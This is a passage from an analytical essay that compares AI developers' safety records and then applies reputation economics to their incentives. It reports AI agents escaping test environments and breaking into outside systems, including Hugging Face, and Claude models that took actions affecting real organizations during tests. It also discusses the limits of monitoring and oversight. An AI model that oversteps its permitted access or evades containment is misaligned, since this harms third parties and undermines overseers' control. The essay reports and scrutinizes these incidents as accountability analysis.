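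Anthropic later found that its search had missed some transcripts with internet access, which revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An initial scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four.

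In all four incidents, an outside partner had accidentally connected Claude's tests to the internet, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. OpenAI's agents had to get out of their test environment, so their behavior is more worrying. But Anthropic was slower to notice. It discovered the January incident about seven months later, while OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents within about a week of the attack's end. OpenAI had the advantage that its victim had announced the break-in.

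A setup mistake is a harder explanation to support for a British government test, because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The institute asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's managers bear less responsibility for the setup because the institute ran the test, but the company had trained the model.

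Anthropic's explanation also changed. Calvin cites a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published later, on August 31, blamed both weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Amodei listed the letter among the things Anthropic could have handled better.

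This resembles OpenAI's July 28 assurance about its other models. Both companies gave a reassuring account, then publicly corrected it with a less favorable one. Neither case proves an intent to mislead. Anthropic's mistake deserves at least as much attention because the company made the claim to legislators.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, which investigated OpenAI's agents, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. For example, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no."

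In its August report, which covers models up to July 15, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

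That is a serious criticism, because a company that relies on its models' limits for safety becomes less safe as those models improve. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions after the company's feedback.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. This supports Anthropic's argument that such thresholds are hard to apply. It also shows the danger of letting a company judge for itself whether it has crossed one.

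METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on METR's word.

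Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can withdraw, and ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Friendship would tend to soften a review, so these ties are a reason to discount METR's reassurances, including its favorable remarks about OpenAI, more than its criticisms.

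Some of the worst news about Anthropic comes from its own reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* cites the August report's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. These filters were the company's main example of a safeguard that its old policy had pushed it to build. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose. Anthropic deserves that credit for candor, but leaving the filters off for eleven months was a failure of competence.

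### Disputes over military use

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military uses of their models. The institute's reviewers explicitly considered the issue only for Anthropic, criticizing its "questionable military engagements."

They were referring partly to a reported link between Claude and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use would not have violated Anthropic's limits because a human made the final decision. For someone judging the company, the first answer is more troubling, because a limit on how customers use a model does little if the company can't find out whether they respect it.

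Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This is among the strongest evidence that any of the five companies keeps its commitments, because Anthropic kept to a stated limit at a known financial cost. Opponents of all military work will still object to what the limits allow, and people who want companies to support the armed forces may object to the refusal, but these objections don't bear on whether Anthropic kept its word.

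### Exposure, age and disclosure

Some of the differences between the companies' records come from their size. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, including many teenagers and people seeking emotional support. Comparing lawsuits over deaths per user would not fully correct for this, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Even if the rates were equal, that would not mean Claude was as safe as ChatGPT for a vulnerable teenager.

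Age also affects the comparison. Google (founded in 1998) and Meta (2004) have had many more years in which to lose cases than Anthropic (2021) and xAI (2023), and most of the older companies' losses have little to do with AI. Adjusting for age does not improve xAI's record, because it has drawn investigations on several continents within three years of its founding.

Disclosure affects the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic most. Outsiders know about Anthropic's missing filters and its fourth break-in because the company looked for problems and published what it found. They know from OpenAI itself that it restarted its tests on July 7. Google DeepMind's shorter list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that it contains its models better.

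A company can also disclose a great deal and still be careless, so disclosing an incident should not excuse it. The fairest approach is to count the incident against the company's competence and the voluntary report in favor of its candor, and to give rivals no credit for reporting nothing.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral

That rule is most needed for companies that outsiders know little about. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France have few reported safety incidents, but none has published a safety framework or answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. China has no system for protecting whistleblowers on AI safety, so a safety researcher at DeepSeek who saw what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026 would have fewer protected ways to report it.

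South Korea's privacy regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek's app that year. After an AI agent at Alibaba acted without permission, the institute's reviewers thought the company had dealt with the incident properly. They also praised Alibaba for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies. Alibaba denies American allegations of ties to the Chinese military. Mistral's leaders often play down the most extreme risks of AI, and its models do poorly on safety benchmarks.

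All three companies release at least some of their models for anyone to download. Independent researchers can test these models without the developer's permission, which makes some claims about their abilities easier to check than claims about ChatGPT. But testing a model doesn't show whether managers listened to a warning or told a regulator the truth. An observer judging DeepSeek's candor should stay close to the base rate for AI developers, because having few scandals doesn't justify ranking it above OpenAI, and its silence alone doesn't prove that it behaves worse.

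### Which differences remain

Several apparent differences between OpenAI and other AI companies become very small after accounting for exposure, age and disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all retreated from pause pledges. OpenAI and Google have both published safety reports late, and a company's total number of lawsuits mostly reflects its size. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic has a better record than OpenAI on known containment failures, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems and the company took longer to find out.

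xAI's poor record survives every correction. It is the youngest of the five companies and makes few promises it could be caught breaking, yet it misdescribed its legal status in court and released an image tool with an obvious potential for abuse. No body outside Musk's control appears able to stop a release.

The companies also differ in who can overrule management, and this difference comes from legal documents rather than news coverage. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a check on management that Google, Meta and xAI lack. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management than OpenAI's Foundation is, but Anthropic's founders will hold more votes than any shareholder at OpenAI. Still, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee has delayed models.

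The clearest remaining difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is how they treat critics. Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses, but there is no public evidence that it threatened to take away equity that employees had already earned or sent broad subpoenas to small nonprofits. OpenAI's exposure to litigation explains only part of this difference, since Musk's lawsuit did not require it to ask Encode for documents about SB 53. OpenAI is not the worst of the five companies in its treatment of critics, because Meta's action against Wynn-Williams is at least as harsh as anything OpenAI has done to any single former employee.

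The two companies' handling of safety warnings is still hard to compare because OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff knew before the Hugging Face attack, while outsiders have no equally detailed account of what Anthropic's managers knew about the missing filters. An evaluator with equal access to both companies' internal messages could find out whether Anthropic's managers missed or overruled warnings in the same way.

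## When the fear of losing a reputation keeps a company honest

A company that expects people to judge it by its record has a reason to behave well, even if its managers don't care about honesty. Economists have worked out the conditions under which that reason is strong enough to keep a company honest. AI companies meet those conditions only partly, and least of all in their highest-stakes decisions.

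### When keeping a promise pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court can force it to. They assumed that managers care only about money and that customers tell one another everything, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses them all. Even then, a firm can gain by cheating if competition has pushed prices down to cost, because it makes no profit on future sales and so loses nothing when its customers leave. It stays honest only if the continuing profits it expects are worth more today than the one-time gain from cheating.

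Real customers don't hear about every broken promise. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the loss by the chance that people find out. A company that cares only about money then keeps a promise when:

gain from breaking it < chance of detection × future profit lost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test it had promised to run, but would lose $4.5 billion in future profit if customers found out. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $0.9 billion, so the company skips the test. With a 30 percent chance, the expected loss is $1.35 billion, so the company runs the test, as it would at any chance above about 22 percent.

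In 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps with Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom with John Roberts, showed how doubt about a company's character can strengthen this incentive. Their standard example is a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another. A price war in the last town would only cost the chain money, so the rival there doesn't expect one. The same reasoning applies to the town before it, and so on back to the first. But if rivals think the chain might be the kind that always fights, even a chain that isn't has a reason to fight early on, to keep them unsure. In the same way, an unprincipled company may imitate a principled one for years while enough future business depends on it, but it stops near the end, when little of that business remains.

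### Why reputations fade

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) model a company whose conduct outsiders can observe only through imperfect signs. The company is either committed to good conduct or merely pursuing its own interest, and outsiders don't know which. If a self-interested company wouldn't choose good conduct in a one-off deal, outsiders almost certainly discover the company's type in the end.

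A very good reputation does little to deter small lapses, because a single lapse barely changes what outsiders believe. Suppose outsiders are 99 percent sure that a company is committed, and then see an incident that is twice as likely at an uncommitted one. Their confidence falls only to 98 percent. The company loses almost nothing from one lapse, so it commits more. After ten such incidents, with no good news in between, confidence would be down to about 9 percent. If outsiders could observe conduct perfectly, the first lapse would reveal that the company was uncommitted, and fear of that could keep it honest indefinitely.

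The result concerns the long run, and OpenAI is a young company. Cripps and colleagues also point out that a reputation can last if a company's type can change, for instance through new management, because outsiders then never become certain of its type. A company can also permanently keep a reputation for something it would do anyway. OpenAI can keep its reputation for building capable models because capable models sell, but a reputation for holding back a profitable model would eventually fade.

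### How well AI companies meet the conditions

OpenAI has a lot to lose if it damages its reputation. It was worth $852 billion when it filed for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and investors would pay that only if they expected very large profits later. OpenAI's incentive to protect its reputation would shrink if rival models became interchangeable and competition drove prices toward cost.

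A much bigger problem is that outsiders may not find out about an incident. OpenAI's staff saw an agent reach the internet in late May 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until August. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in because it was the victim. When agents damage only their own developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it.

Customers also have trouble rewarding safety. Most pay for capability, and those who would pay more for a careful company can't easily identify one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons," in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims. The paper cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 percent thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed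 financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A company may also bear only part of the reputational damage from its own failures. Trent (2026) argues in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that the public treats AI as a single category, so one company's failure counts against its rivals too. This is partly true, but people do distinguish between AI companies, as reputation rankings show.

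The race between AI companies weakens the incentive further. A reputation is valuable only to a company that will need goodwill later. Managers who believe they are about to gain a decisive lead may stop protecting their company's reputation, like the chain store in its last town, even if they are wrong about the lead.

Finally, a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident at a company worth $1 trillion did $10 trillion of damage to other people, its own loss would be at most a tenth of that. An accident that caused human extinction would leave no customers to stop buying from the company. Anthropic warns investors in its listing document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

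### Good conduct when little is at stake

In the example with a 30 percent chance of detection, fear for its reputation restrains the company only while the gain from breaking a promise is below $1.35 billion. A principled company and an unprincipled one would both keep a hundred promises that were worth $10 million each to break, so that record doesn't help an observer tell them apart. They would behave differently only when breaking a promise would gain them more than $1.35 billion, and perhaps neither has been in that position yet.

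An observer should therefore ask how much a company lost by keeping each promise. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic lost over its limits on military use was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.02 percent of the company's mid-2026 valuation. The government also blacklisted Anthropic, and managers couldn't have known how much business that would cost them. Even so, Anthropic's refusal to drop those limits is weak evidence of what it would do if keeping a commitment meant losing the lead in AI. Before it faced that choice, the company withdrew its pledge to pause.

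Bad conduct at low stakes is more informative than good conduct at low stakes. A company that knowingly breaks a promise for a small gain would probably break a similar one for a large gain. A lapse that managers never noticed is weaker evidence, since they may pay more attention when more is at stake.

### Whether OpenAI has paid for its controversies

Customers punished OpenAI most visibly in February 2026, when it agreed to supply AI for classified military systems hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. U.S. uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28, according to International Business Times UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the app's one-star reviews in Apple's app store rose 775 percent. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States.

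These figures cover a few days, and a large percentage increase in uninstalls can still be a small share of hundreds of millions of users. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. By September, ChatGPT had climbed to fifth in a ranking of American brands by customer loyalty, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Leaps To No. 5 Brand In Loyalty* (2026). The ranking came out two months after the Hugging Face break-in, although some of the answers may predate the break-in. The firm that produced the ranking says that the top brands have "high-frequency, high-dependency relationships" with their customers. People who depend on ChatGPT may keep using it even if they distrust OpenAI, in which case their distrust does the company little harm.

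Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) reported that OpenAI entered the Axios Harris ranking of the 100 most visible companies' reputations at No. 68. OpenAI was No. 68 again in 2026, after the disputes over its exit agreements, its restructuring and the deaths of users, while Anthropic was No. 15 (Axios, 2026). The Harris Poll changed its scoring method that year. It collected the 2026 ratings between February 13 and March 3, so they can't reflect the Musk trial or the break-in.

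OpenAI's rank did not change, but opinion of the company split along party lines. In 2024 its score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Many people may be judging OpenAI more by its political associations than by whether it keeps its promises. Bad reputations can also recover quickly. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) lists UnitedHealth Group, Tesla and Southwest among the year's biggest gainers, and all three had recently faced public backlash. A company that expects the public to forgive it within a couple of years has less reason to fear a scandal.

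Other polls show widespread distrust of the whole industry. In a 2025 Pew survey cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In September 2026, nearly three in four said technology firms do too little to prevent harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Such opinions may lead to stricter laws, but they don't show that OpenAI has been penalized more than its rivals.

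OpenAI's fundraising has become harder, but its controversies don't seem to be the main reason. In September 2026 it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company later cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion because demand fell short. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that investors were balking at the valuation and at how much cash OpenAI needs. Investors were also growing doubtful about AI spending in general, and Anthropic listed in November at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected.

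*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reported the cut two weeks before California sued, so the cut can't have been a response to the lawsuit. Even the lower target is nearly 50% higher than OpenAI's valuation in June, before the break-in and the dismissal of three safety researchers. OpenAI might have been worth more without those events, but no public data isolates their effect.

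Sam Altman linked OpenAI's delayed stock listing to safety, saying in September that "given everything happening with safety," it would be an ill-advised moment to go public (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). He was responding to the uproar after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI developers of moving irresponsibly. If Altman's explanation is right, criticism aimed largely at a rival helped delay OpenAI's listing, which supports Trent's argument about shared costs. But in June, Dina (2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*) had reported that OpenAI was already considering a delay to reach a higher valuation.

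The loss of safety researchers has probably been the most serious consequence of the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Many left in 2024, some for Anthropic. Such departures may not make the company more careful, because the people most likely to object to the next shortcut have left.

OpenAI has sometimes changed its behavior under public pressure. It dropped its threat to former employees' equity within a week of the first press report. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September 2026 as a public-relations move. If that is right, concern for its reputation led OpenAI to put a prominent skeptic on its safety committee, which is useful. The public already knew about the problem in both cases, so neither shows that OpenAI would respond as readily to a problem it could keep quiet.

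### What could replace reputation

Each main proposal would change a different part of the calculation. The table uses the earlier example of a company that can gain $1 billion by skipping a safety test. The numbers are invented, except for the $1 million fine, which is the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53.

| Change | Expected loss from skipping the test | Does the company run it? |
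|---|---|---|
| None: 20% detection, $4.5 billion of lost profit | $0.9 billion | No |
| Evaluators or disclosure laws raise detection to 30% | $1.35 billion | Yes |
| Certification raises the lost profit to $6 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Courts add $2 billion in damages | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| A regulator adds a $1 million fine | $0.9002 billion | No |
| Evaluators, certification and damages together, but the gain is $10 billion | $2.4 billion | No |

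Companies find it harder to hide what happens in internal tests when outside evaluators work inside them. An evaluator at OpenAI in May 2026 might have learned, six weeks before the break-in, that an agent had reached the internet. But evaluators deter misconduct only if they can report it to someone with the power to punish it. OpenAI limited what METR could investigate, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish. Evaluators also have a reason to be gentle with a company that can withdraw their access. A legal right for evaluators to enter companies and report to a regulator would solve much of that problem.

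Independent certification would help customers who want a safer product to find one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare it to car safety, where buyers rely on tests and certificates instead of the dealer's word. A company that lost its certificate would lose sales, so it would have more to fear from breaking a promise. The researchers want certifiers to judge AI systems by their real-world results, which could work well for common harms such as bad medical advice but poorly for a catastrophe that has never happened or an experimental model that no customer uses. Certifiers can also lose their independence if they compete for the business of the companies they judge, as critics say credit rating firms did.

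Liability makes a company pay for harm even when its customers don't care about it, as when the company's agents attack a stranger's computers. But someone still has to detect the harm, and no court can collect more than the company and its insurers have. One answer is to penalize near misses heavily, before a disaster occurs that nobody could pay for. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in is partly an attempt to do that.

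Disclosure duties raise the chance of detection. When they apply to every company, they also remove the advantage that silent companies have over candid ones under a voluntary system, provided that regulators can catch omissions. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The United States has long had a standardized national system for reporting aviation incidents, but it has none for AI.

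Stock-market rules also force some disclosure, but of a different kind. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its filing, warned investors about the risk of human extinction and about its dependence on Dario Amodei's reputation. General warnings like these help protect a company from shareholder lawsuits but reveal little about what staff saw in recent tests. OpenAI's delay postpones the publication of its own filing.

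None of these measures would reliably restrain a company that expected to win the AI race and then no longer need customers or fear courts. Someone would need the power to stop it beforehand. At OpenAI, that could be the Foundation's safety committee, if its authority covers internal tests as well as releases.
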